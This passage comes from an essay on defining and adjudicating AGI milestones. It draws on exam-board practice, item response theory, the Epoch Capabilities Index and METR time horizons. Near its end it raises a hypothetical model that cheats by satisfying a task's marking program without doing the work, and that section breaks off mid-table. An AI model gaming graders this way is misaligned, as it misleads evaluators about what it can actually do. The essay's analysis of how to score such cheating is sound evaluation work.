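
### Who gives the verdict

Someone has to interpret even a complete and honest set of results. A developer's own verdict is the quickest and rests on the most information, including failures that outsiders never see, but it is also the least credible when the developer stands to gain. Brockman gave no criterion for his remark, and the closest outside evidence on the Charter's standard of economically valuable work was discouraging. Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according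 to Live Science.

A test's operator is in a better position to certify a score. ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, published the costs and claimed no more than its evidence supported. But operators also want developers to keep using their tests and giving them early access to new models. Marcus complains that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an advance look at Astra. More importantly, an operator's authority covers only its own test. ARC Prize can say that Astra matched people on the hidden games in its test, but it has no special authority to say whether Astra can do most jobs.

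A vote of experts can take into account anything the voters know about a system, including evidence that did not exist when someone wrote the question, and a developer cannot train a model to pass it. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts and accomplished forecasters when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus also uses a vote when people dispute a claim.

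A vote among experts adds more when they judge independently. If each of eleven experts has a 70% chance of being right, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all eleven rely on the same launch post, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the majority will be right little more than 70% of the time. A panel with its own access to the system and a budget for running tests would therefore be much more useful than a larger panel that only reads announcements.

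The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as democracy or art, both describe a thing and praise it, and that competent people will go on disagreeing about them however much evidence they have. Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" is at least partly like this. If so, a split vote may mean that the experts are applying different definitions, rather than that some of them have misjudged the system. A vote works best when the voters answer a narrower question, such as whether the system met a written criterion.

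### A contract that depended on AGI

The most expensive attempt to appoint a judge of whether AGI had arrived was a clause in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. Microsoft had rights only to the technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by declaring that it had. The clause used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

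In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. People mocked this definition, and it is a strange account of intelligence, since a narrow system with a monopoly might pass the test, while a system given away for free would fail it even if it were brilliant. But it suited a contract better than the wording of OpenAI's Charter, because both companies could understand the number. They could still have disagreed about whether the test had been met, because it depended on a forecast of what a system could earn, and accountants can check only profits already made.

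In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a more conventional for-profit company, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. They also lowered the stakes of a declaration by securing Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

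The panel was a clear improvement, because the party that benefited from the verdict no longer decided it, but the companies announced no members, rules of evidence or procedure for appeal. They also gave the panel no test, so the experts would have had to decide what "most" and "economically valuable" meant. Billions of dollars would have depended on the answer, and the losing side would have had a strong reason to dispute their interpretation.

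On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract before anyone had to apply it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that this also ended the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 without exclusivity, however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030, up to a cap.

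The companies had other motives, including OpenAI's wish to sell its models through Amazon. But it is telling that two companies with excellent lawyers, and more reason than anyone to define AGI precisely, chose a calendar date instead. Four months later, Brockman could suggest, with no loss to Microsoft, that AGI had arrived.

### Who certifies, who can appeal and who can revise

Aguilera Briones's questions about who stands behind a definition apply equally well to the three adjudicators that came closest to ruling on OpenAI's systems.

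| | Brockman's remark | ARC Prize's score | The October 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criterion? | He gave none | ARC Prize | OpenAI, in its Charter |
| Who gains from a "yes"? | OpenAI | The developer, and to some extent the test's reputation | OpenAI, at Microsoft's expense |
| Who certifies it? | Nobody | ARC Prize | The panel, after a declaration by OpenAI |
| Who can appeal? | There is no ruling to appeal | Developers can complain in public | The companies announced no procedure |
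| Who may revise the criterion? | OpenAI | ARC Prize | The two companies |

None of the three had a proper appeal process. OpenAI's blog post in July worked rather like an appeal, since ARC Prize was publishing adapter results five weeks later, but a small developer without OpenAI's audience might have had less success. A formal appeal should be open to critics of a pass as well as to the developer, with a deadline and limited grounds, such as a wrong answer key, a breach of the test conditions or an undisclosed interest. Without these limits, the losing side can use every appeal to reopen the question of what intelligence is.

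The power to revise the criterion matters even more. OpenAI and Microsoft could change their contract without anyone else's consent, which was reasonable for a private agreement. If a government had copied their definition into a law, it would have needed its own right to keep or amend the wording. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public body's capacity to contest, certify and revise a definition it has taken from a company.

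### What to fix before the test

Much of the argument about Astra could have been avoided if a milestone definition had settled these conditions before anyone saw a score:

- *The system.* The developer names the exact model and reasoning effort, and says whether customers can buy it.
- *The harness.* The definition states what the model may keep between requests and which tools it may use, and gives the human comparison group the same kinds of help where possible.
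- *The attempts.* It fixes the number of runs, the budget and whether the first run, the average or the best one counts.
- *The comparison group.* It says who the people are, how long they have and whether the system has to match the median or the best of them.
- *The report.* The developer registers every test it will run and publishes every result. If a number changes later, it says what changed and why, as Chen suggests.
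- *The verdict.* The definition names the adjudicator, who pays for it, who can appeal and which single published record counts. (François Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table has 62.7%.)

For ARC-AGI-3, such a definition might require an average score of 90% over three runs on the hidden games of a named version. All three runs would use one effort level chosen beforehand, and each could cost no more than $20,000. The harness would keep the model's own reasoning but would not let it write programs. Judging by ARC Prize's table, Astra would probably pass at any effort level from medium upwards. With the Standard harness instead, it would fail at all of those levels, on both score and cost. People could still argue about which definition was the better milestone, but they would have to do so before the result was known, when nobody could be sure which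 side the argument would help.

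## How human examinations keep a standard while changing the questions

For about a century, examination boards have set a standard in advance and asked different questions at each sitting. They have also seen how scores change when a high-stakes test stays the same for years.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence scale in 1905 to help French schools find children who needed special teaching. An examiner tested one child at a time with tasks of increasing difficulty. In 1917 the United States Army needed to sort recruits much faster, so its psychologists wrote the Army Alpha, a printed test that a whole room could take at once. More than a million men took it. Carl Brigham, who had worked on the army tests, then led the design of the SAT. About 8,000 applicants to American colleges took it when it was first given in 1926.

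All three tests helped officials make decisions about individuals. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, much early large-scale testing selected people for the military and industry, and admissions tests followed a similar model. A college may have to compare applicants who sat different papers in different months, so a score of 600 has to mean the same on every paper. An AI milestone needs the same consistency because systems may reach it in different years.

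### How a board replaces its questions

An exam board typically keeps its questions in a secret item bank, with a record of how earlier candidates did on each one. It often tests new questions by mixing them into a live paper without counting them towards the score. Candidates cannot tell which questions count, so they try equally hard on all of them. The board then drops any question that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones, because it is probably ambiguous or has a wrong answer key. Humanity's Last Exam did nearly the opposite when it kept questions because strong models got them wrong.

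To find out whether a new exam paper is harder than the last one, the exam board repeats some old questions, called anchor items. For example, two papers with 80 questions each might share 20.

1. Last year's candidates averaged 12 on the shared questions and 42 on the other 60.
2. This year's candidates also average 12 on the shared questions, but only 36 on the other 60.
3. The two groups seem equally able, so the new questions are probably harder, by about six marks.
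4. If the pass mark was 56 last year, the board lowers it to about 50.

This works only if the anchors stay secret. If they had leaked, this year's candidates might have averaged 15 on them. The board would then have overestimated both the candidates' ability and the difficulty of the new questions, and lowered the pass mark too far.

### How a panel sets the pass mark

An exam board can use anchors to carry a pass mark from one paper to the next, but it first has to set one. It can base that mark on how candidates rank in a group, for example by passing the top 30%, or on a standard set by subject experts. *Educational Measurement* describes both as normal ways of reporting scores.

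The best-known procedure for experts is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each member of a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. In this invented example, three judges rate a four-question paper:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
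|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Expected marks out of 4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The pass mark is 2.4 out of 4, or 60%. If the board replaces question 4 with an easier one that the panel rates at 65%, the expected total rises to 2.7, and the pass mark rises to 67.5% to keep the standard the same.

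AI milestones usually fix the required score instead. A contract that required 90% on FrontierMath would still have required 90% after Epoch AI's corrections, even though the corrections changed what a system had to do to reach that score. It would be better to describe what a barely sufficient system can do and have a panel work out the required percentage again for each version of the benchmark.

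The pass mark depends on who the judges are. Judge A alone would have set it at 65% and judge B at 55%, so anyone who wants a lenient standard can look for lenient judges. Experts also tend to misjudge how hard a question is for someone less expert. Boards often show the judges how real candidates did and let them revise their estimates.

### Every state above average

In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a physician who ran a small campaign group called Friends for Education, asked all fifty American states for their results on commercial school tests. No state was below the national norm at elementary level. Of the 3,503 school districts whose results he also collected, 82% were above the norm (Cannell, 1987, *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*). The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after Garrison Keillor's mythical town (Los Angeles Times,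 *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*).

Such a result is arithmetically possible because publishers compared pupils with an earlier sample, the norm group, rather than with the average of everyone taking the test. A publisher tried each test on a norm group and usually kept using that group for eight to ten years. West Virginia had the lowest mathematics scores among the states that gave one particular test to all their third graders, but parents there heard that the state's third graders were at the 54th percentile.

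Publishers replied that pupils had improved since the norm groups took the tests (Education Week, 1988). Cannell thought instead that the norm groups were too weak from the start, because they had no special preparation and included more children in special education. Arkansas and Oklahoma, which did poorly on other measures, had scored at about the 60th percentile in the first year of a newly normed test. He also thought scores kept rising because the questions stayed the same and teachers built them into their lessons. Scores did not rise that year in the three states that varied the questions or the pupils tested, while every state that reused the same commercial questions reported a gain.

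Three states are not many, and Cannell's most dramatic example is ambiguous. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of a test with a five-year-old one, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Teachers might have been preparing pupils for the old questions. Or American pupils might really have improved, so that the newer norm group was stronger and the same children ranked lower against it.

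### Giving the old test again

Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard found a way to separate the two explanations. If pupils had really improved, they should still do well on the old test after teachers had switched to preparing them for the new one. If the gains came from preparation for that particular test, scores on it should fall.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that published each school's results. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in randomly chosen classrooms across 36 schools.

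The scores below are grade equivalents, in which 0.1 is one month of schooling. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, and it was the national norm when this district held its tests.

| Median school | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test given again in 1990, original norms | 3.83 | About 3.4 |
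| The same 1990 results, newer norms | 3.7 | Slightly above 3.1 |

The district's own mathematics results dipped in 1987 and had fully recovered by 1990. But on the old test, which teachers had stopped using, pupils were about four months behind the pupils of 1986. With norms of similar age, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the new one. It scored 3.7 both on the new test before anyone was used to it and on the old test after teachers had dropped it. The exact match is partly luck, since the two tests have different scales, but it suggests that familiarity with the current test raised scores by about half a school year.

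About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so the scores compared come from the same children. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the district's test and the 51st on the old one. The reading results are less clear, because scores on the new test hardly rose after 1987, and by 1990 the median school did almost equally well on both reading tests.

Pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with the same format but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. This test did not count either, but the scores were within one month of the official ones. The schools' ethnic make-up also had not changed enough on average to explain the fall.

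The parallel form is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone building AI tests. Because pupils did as well on new questions of the same kind, they probably hadn't memorised the official ones. The inflation came from what the two forms had in common, such as the choice of topics and the way of asking about them. In a separate comparison, other pupils took a test of the same mathematics content that included open-ended questions. They scored seven months lower on this test than on the district's, even after Koretz and colleagues adjusted for the harder format using results from two other districts.

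A parallel test with new questions, such as GSM1k for arithmetic, can expose a model that has memorised answers, but it may miss one whose developer has trained it narrowly for that type of question. Detecting scores inflated by such training requires testing the same ability with a different type of question.

Phelps (2005) argues that Cannell's data point to cheating and lax security, and contain no evidence that high stakes inflate scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon* describes the 1991 study as a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. This complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study in the same district. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts feared the political risk, and one site still withdrew weeks before testing. They also did not give a discarded test again in a low-stakes district, so they could not show that the stakes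 caused the inflation. Their evidence that scores were inflated, at least in mathematics, is much stronger than their evidence of the cause.

Cannell's remedy was to publish the curriculum, keep the questions secret and never use a question twice. Taken literally, the last rule would abolish anchor items, which are questions repeated across papers so that results can be compared. Without them, a board would find it much harder to tell whether scores fell because the pupils were weaker or the paper was harder.

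### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its founders decided not to report results for individual pupils or schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare anyone for it. They planned to publish the percentage of people who answered each question correctly, rather than an overall score (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Readers could not make sense of hundreds of percentages, and averages from different years covered different questions, because NAEP released some questions after each round and wrote new ones.

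The Educational Testing Service, a nonprofit test maker, took over in 1983 and redesigned the assessment. To connect its results with earlier ones, it ran two versions of the reading test from 1984, a larger one using the new methods and a smaller one repeating the old procedures.

In 1986 the larger version showed that the estimated reading ability of 17-year-olds had dropped sharply in two years. That of 9-year-olds had also dropped, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. The results seemed implausible, and NAEP delayed them while it looked for an explanation. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director as saying, "This is posing a real mystery here for us."

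A government panel chaired by Haertel concluded that changes to the test were the most likely cause of the decline. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their background. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that one cause might be the move away from phonics in the early grades (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*). Haertel replied that curriculum changes do not happen that fast.

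NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. Its analysts concluded that reading had declined slightly by 1986 and then returned to its 1984 level, so Chall may have been right about a small part of the drop. The official trend figures from the National Center for Education Statistics omit 1986. They show 17-year-olds averaging 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988, and 9-year-olds averaging 211 and 212.

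Reusing the 1984 questions had not kept the measurement the same, because pupils met them in a different context. The analysts blamed most of the drop on this change. Zwick (1992) likewise attributes the anomaly partly to changes in the order of the questions and what surrounded them. The same question can be harder near the end of a booklet, when pupils are tired or short of time.

*'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Albert Beaton, who led the original investigation, repeated the advice not to change the measure but added that nobody could follow it precisely in practice.

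### An old test beside a new one

NAEP could not stop changing its tests, because schools were changing what they taught. Its 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP addressed this in the early 1990s by completely separating the two versions it had begun running before the anomaly. The main assessment got new content and its own scale. The long-term trend assessment stayed almost unchanged through the 1990s, so researchers could compare its scores with those of the early 1970s.

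The unchanged test did not stay fully comparable over time. Haertel points out that a fixed question's meaning can change as the world does. In 1994, NAEP's statisticians found that three of the 195 reading questions in the trend test no longer behaved as they had, and treated them as new. By 2004, many of the science questions were so out of date that NAEP's governing board suspended the science trend. Where the main and trend assessments cover the same years, their results differ slightly.

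When NAEP changed its trend test in 2004, it ran a bridge study, in which some pupils took the old version and others took the new one in the same year. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the change in the test. The average reading score of 9-year-olds was 219 under the old procedures and 216 under the new ones. The difference was one point at the 90th percentile but seven points at the 10th, partly because new help for pupils with disabilities meant that schools excluded fewer of them. Adding three points to every new score would therefore have been wrong for most pupils. NAEP instead published both results for 2004, so that researchers could compare earlier years with the old version and later years with the new one.

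### What works for machines

A bridge study should be easier with AI systems than with children. NAEP needs two large random groups because a child who takes one version has practised for the other. An evaluator can give the same model both versions as many times as the budget allows, provided that nothing carries over between runs. A benchmark's owner who reruns systems after correcting the questions should compare old and new scores for systems at several levels of ability, since a correction may raise the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones.

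The lesson of 1986 also applies to AI tests, where the context of a question includes the prompt, the tools and the harness. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that this context can matter much more than the order of questions in a booklet. To keep an AI test unchanged, evaluators therefore need to keep the harness unchanged too. If they want a better harness for a new generation of models, they can run it alongside the old one for a while, as NAEP did with its procedures.

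Expert panels can set pass marks for machines when the milestone is a human standard. For example, accountants can estimate how a barely qualified accountant would do on each question, and that estimate does not depend on whether a person or a machine takes the test. The pass mark does not establish whether a machine has the same ability as a person with the same score.

Other practices depend on how people learn and forget. The 1991 experiment worked because the old test had become unfamiliar. Teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it, and the third graders of 1990 had not been in third grade when the district last used it. A person also usually sits an examination only once or twice and could not memorise every past paper online. An abandoned AI benchmark, however, is still on the web, and each new model may train on it again, along with solutions and discussions posted since. To repeat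 the experiment with AI, evaluators would need an old test that had stayed secret the whole time, even from the companies whose models had taken it.

Testing new questions in advance is a problem for the same reason. A school board can try a question on several hundred pupils who will never sit the real paper. A benchmark's owner who tries new questions on commercial models may expose the questions to the companies whose later models will take the test. The owner can try them on people instead, but this shows only how hard the questions are for people.

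AI systems also do not form a stable population. American 17-year-olds in 1986 were much like those of 1984, so NAEP's staff could tell that something was wrong when their average reading score collapsed. AI evaluators cannot rely on this check, because a jump as large as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, which would have started an investigation in a school test, can be real in AI. Using one year's models as a norm group would not help either. There are few of them, many have similar training data, and the next year's models could all score above the group's average without any teaching to the test.

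The two-track arrangement seems the most promising of these practices for a long-lived AI milestone. An independent body would keep one secret test and its harness unchanged, use it sparingly, and run a second, regularly renewed test beside it. If scores rose on only one test, the body would look for leaks, narrow training or outdated questions before anyone announced a milestone.

Someone would have to pay for the old test after developers had lost interest in it. Congress has required NAEP to continue its trend assessment in reading and mathematics, but the round planned for 2016 was postponed twice, mainly for lack of money. LA School Report describes newer results from the assessment, in which 9-year-olds did better than in 2022. A milestone contract could create a similar obligation by naming who must run the old test, how often, and who must pay for it.

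## Putting old and new tests on one scale

A pass mark on one test can't be used to judge scores on another, so a body that runs an old test beside a new one could define the milestone as a point on a common scale that covers both. Testers call placing scores from different tests on one scale "linking". Examination boards link tests through questions that appear in both, while AI evaluators usually use systems that have taken both.

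### A curve for each test

The mathematics comes from item response theory. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. For benchmarks it takes this form:

expected score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the system's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. The steepness, *a*, controls how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number *x* into a fraction between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

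Suppose a system has a capability of 150 and takes two tests that both have a steepness of 0.1.

1. The old test has a difficulty of 130. The formula gives logistic(0.1 × 20) = logistic(2), or about 88%.
2. The new test has a difficulty of 160. The formula gives logistic(0.1 × −10) = logistic(−1), or about 27%.

If the milestone is a capability of 150, a score of 88% on the old test and a score of 27% on the new one are equally good evidence that the system has reached it. A successor with a capability of 160 should score 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one. This improvement adds only 7 percentage points to the old test's score, compared with 23 to the new one's, because the old test is close to saturation.

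Real tests differ in steepness too. Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a programming benchmark, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but that ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21 and WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08. A system needs about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. The steeper test is better at separating systems of nearly equal ability, but it is useful over a much narrower range of capability.

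### How shared systems tie two tests together

Nobody knows the capabilities and difficulties in advance, so evaluators have to estimate them from the scores. In the example, the scores of 88% and 27% correspond to values of 2 and −1 inside the logistic function. With a steepness of 0.1, that difference of 3 makes the new test 30 points harder than the old one. The system's own capability cancels out, so any other system that took both tests should give the same result, apart from chance. If evaluators don't know how steep the tests are, they need at least two systems of different ability that took both tests, and preferably many more.

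A third test can join the scale even if it shares systems only with the second. Evaluators can then compare a system from 2026 with one from 2023 even if the two were never run on the same test, although errors accumulate along the chain of tests.

Old and new tests cannot be put on one scale without overlap in the systems that took them. Suppose every system built before 2025 took only old tests and every later system took only new ones. Adding 20 points to the capability of every later system and to the difficulty of every new test would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, because the difference between each system's capability and the difficulty of the tests it took would stay the same. The data would fit equally well whether the later systems were far better than the earlier ones or no better at all. The only remedy is to run some old systems on the new tests, or new systems on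 the old ones.

The shared systems also have to score in the middle of the range. With a steepness of 0.1, the difference between 50% and 51% represents 0.4 points of capability, but the difference between 98% and 99% represents 7 points. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If they limit a flawless system to 88%, the formula places it 20 points above the test's difficulty no matter how capable it is. A replacement test should therefore be ready while good systems still miss a fair number of questions on the old one.

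### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests.

A computer program estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Although Ho and colleagues gave the program no information about release dates or computing power, the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose steadily over time, and the ranking broadly matched users' impressions. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation. This is encouraging but not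 an independent check, because the same scores were used to fit the model.

Shifting or stretching the scale leaves every prediction the same, so someone has to choose its zero point and unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old common-sense test, to 0 and its steepness to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now fits the model with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each system. The index includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

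New tests are the hardest to place on the scale. When a test is too difficult for nearly every system, almost all its scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the model overestimates the test's difficulty. If a system does unexpectedly well on such a test, the model may overestimate that system's ability until more systems have taken the test.

Anthropic built its internal version of the index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, to the public data, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group. The public and private data overlap only sparsely, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

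### Values that move

Epoch AI refits the whole model when new results come in, so a system's value can shift even if nobody has retested it. The next table compares an earlier edition with the one from September 2026.

| System | Earlier edition | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 |
| Grok 4 | 147.42 | 146.91 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 |

If a milestone had required an index above 147, Grok 4 would have passed in the earlier edition and failed in September, and o3 would have done the opposite. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these two systems were three to five points wide, so it never claimed enough precision to separate them. The milestone would reflect that uncertainty only if its rule included the intervals.

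The values of the newest systems shift more. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a value of 159. ProPakistani reported 160 in June, and Epoch AI's September edition has 161.71. The leading systems have been gaining about 14 points a year, so this 2.7-point rise equals about ten weeks of progress. Some of the rise may come from new test results for the model itself.

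The two anchor systems can also cause problems. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 20 index points cover a difference of 0.84. Suppose a later system has a capability of 3.10.

1. It is 1.29 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives it an index of 130 + 20 × 1.29/0.84, or about 160.7.
2. A refit raises the estimate for GPT-5 slightly, to 2.70, and leaves the other two unchanged. The 20 points now cover a difference of 0.89.
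3. The later system's index becomes 130 + 20 × 1.29/0.89, or about 159.0.

The system's score has fallen below 160 because the estimate for a different system changed. The further a system scores above GPT-5, the more a small error in the anchors changes its score.

### What "index above X" gains and loses

The main advantage of a milestone on the index is that it can stay in use after any one test becomes too easy. When the best systems no longer miss questions on a benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one without moving the threshold, as long as some of the same systems have been tested on the new benchmark and the others.

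A single leaked test also distorts the estimate less when several tests are combined. Suppose a system takes eight tests, all with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, and would score 50% on each without a leak, which corresponds to a capability of 150. If a leak raises one score to 90%, that test alone would put the system's capability at 172. The average over all eight tests would be 55%, which corresponds to 152. The remaining error of 2 points could still push the system past a milestone's threshold.

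The protection fails if a developer trains for most of the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that it would then overestimate the developer's system, and sees some evidence that developers of openly released models train for tests more aggressively than others. If nearly every developer trains on the same leaked test, the estimate of that test's difficulty will be too low. A system whose developer kept the test out of its training data would then get a lower score than it deserved.

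Selective reporting can have a similar effect. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

Whoever chooses the benchmarks still has a lot of power. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. They also suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI has full rights over the index, which removes one concern about Google DeepMind's involvement. A milestone's definition should still list the benchmarks and specify who may change that list.

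The balance of subjects in an index affects which system ranks first. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so an index with more software engineering might have reversed the order. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) finds one dominant factor across twelve benchmarks, although several factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis somewhat better than one did. A milestone could require a minimum score in each subject as well as overall. If that minimum were 165, Astra would pass overall but fail in software engineering.

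The more serious loss is that nobody can tell from an index of 165 what a system can do. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves". Its curves convert an index value into expected benchmark scores (150 corresponds to about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI), but they don't show what real-world work a system could do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

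An index threshold therefore works best as a trigger for something else, such as a closer examination of a system or stricter precautions. Whoever writes the threshold must either freeze one edition of the index, with its benchmarks, difficulties and slopes, and place every later system on that scale, or use the current edition. Freezing an edition keeps the threshold fixed, but its tests will saturate as any others do. If the threshold uses the current edition, refits will move some systems across it.

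With the current edition of the index, people who set a threshold can at least avoid declaring a pass too early by requiring the lower end of the 90% interval to be above it. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an index of 162.48, but its interval started at 159.33, so it would have passed a simple threshold of 160 and failed the stricter rule. The stricter rule would be less suitable for a danger threshold, where missing a capable system is a worse mistake than declaring a pass too early.

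### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Some milestones concern how fast the index rises rather than how high it is. METR used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the company's models had begun to improve 1.9 times as fast as before. thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 until METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only the public models would therefore have got a lower figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

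Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects such changes by simulating data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. In simulated data with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real scores, it found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just below their cut-off of two.

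A speed is meaningful only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale, and Epoch AI says that in theory it does. The forum post *General capability* raises the more basic objection that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. This matters less for a threshold set at a given level, because stretching part of the scale does not change which systems are above that level.

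### A scale in human working time

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR times people completing a large set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, not how long the model can work.

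For example, suppose the odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 95% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. A milestone stated in hours therefore also has to specify a success rate.

A time horizon, such as "half of the tasks that take a person a week", is much easier to understand than an index score of 165. The two scales are closely related, at least for the systems Ho and colleagues studied, where estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. If that still held, a score of 165 would mean a horizon about eight times as long as GPT-5's.

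The time horizon also has a ceiling. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the evaluators can only guess where its success rate would fall to half. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The human times for these tasks are estimates, and if METR's estimates were all double the true times, a horizon that depended on them would also be doubled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the account of that update, describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

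Cheating poses another problem, because a model may find a way to satisfy the program that marks a task without doing the work. Suppose that on sixteen-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 45% of its attempts, cheats in 15% and fails in 40%. With the curve from the previous example, the rule for counting the cheating makes a large difference:

| How the evaluators count cheating | Success rate at sixteen hours | Time horizon |
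|---|---|---|
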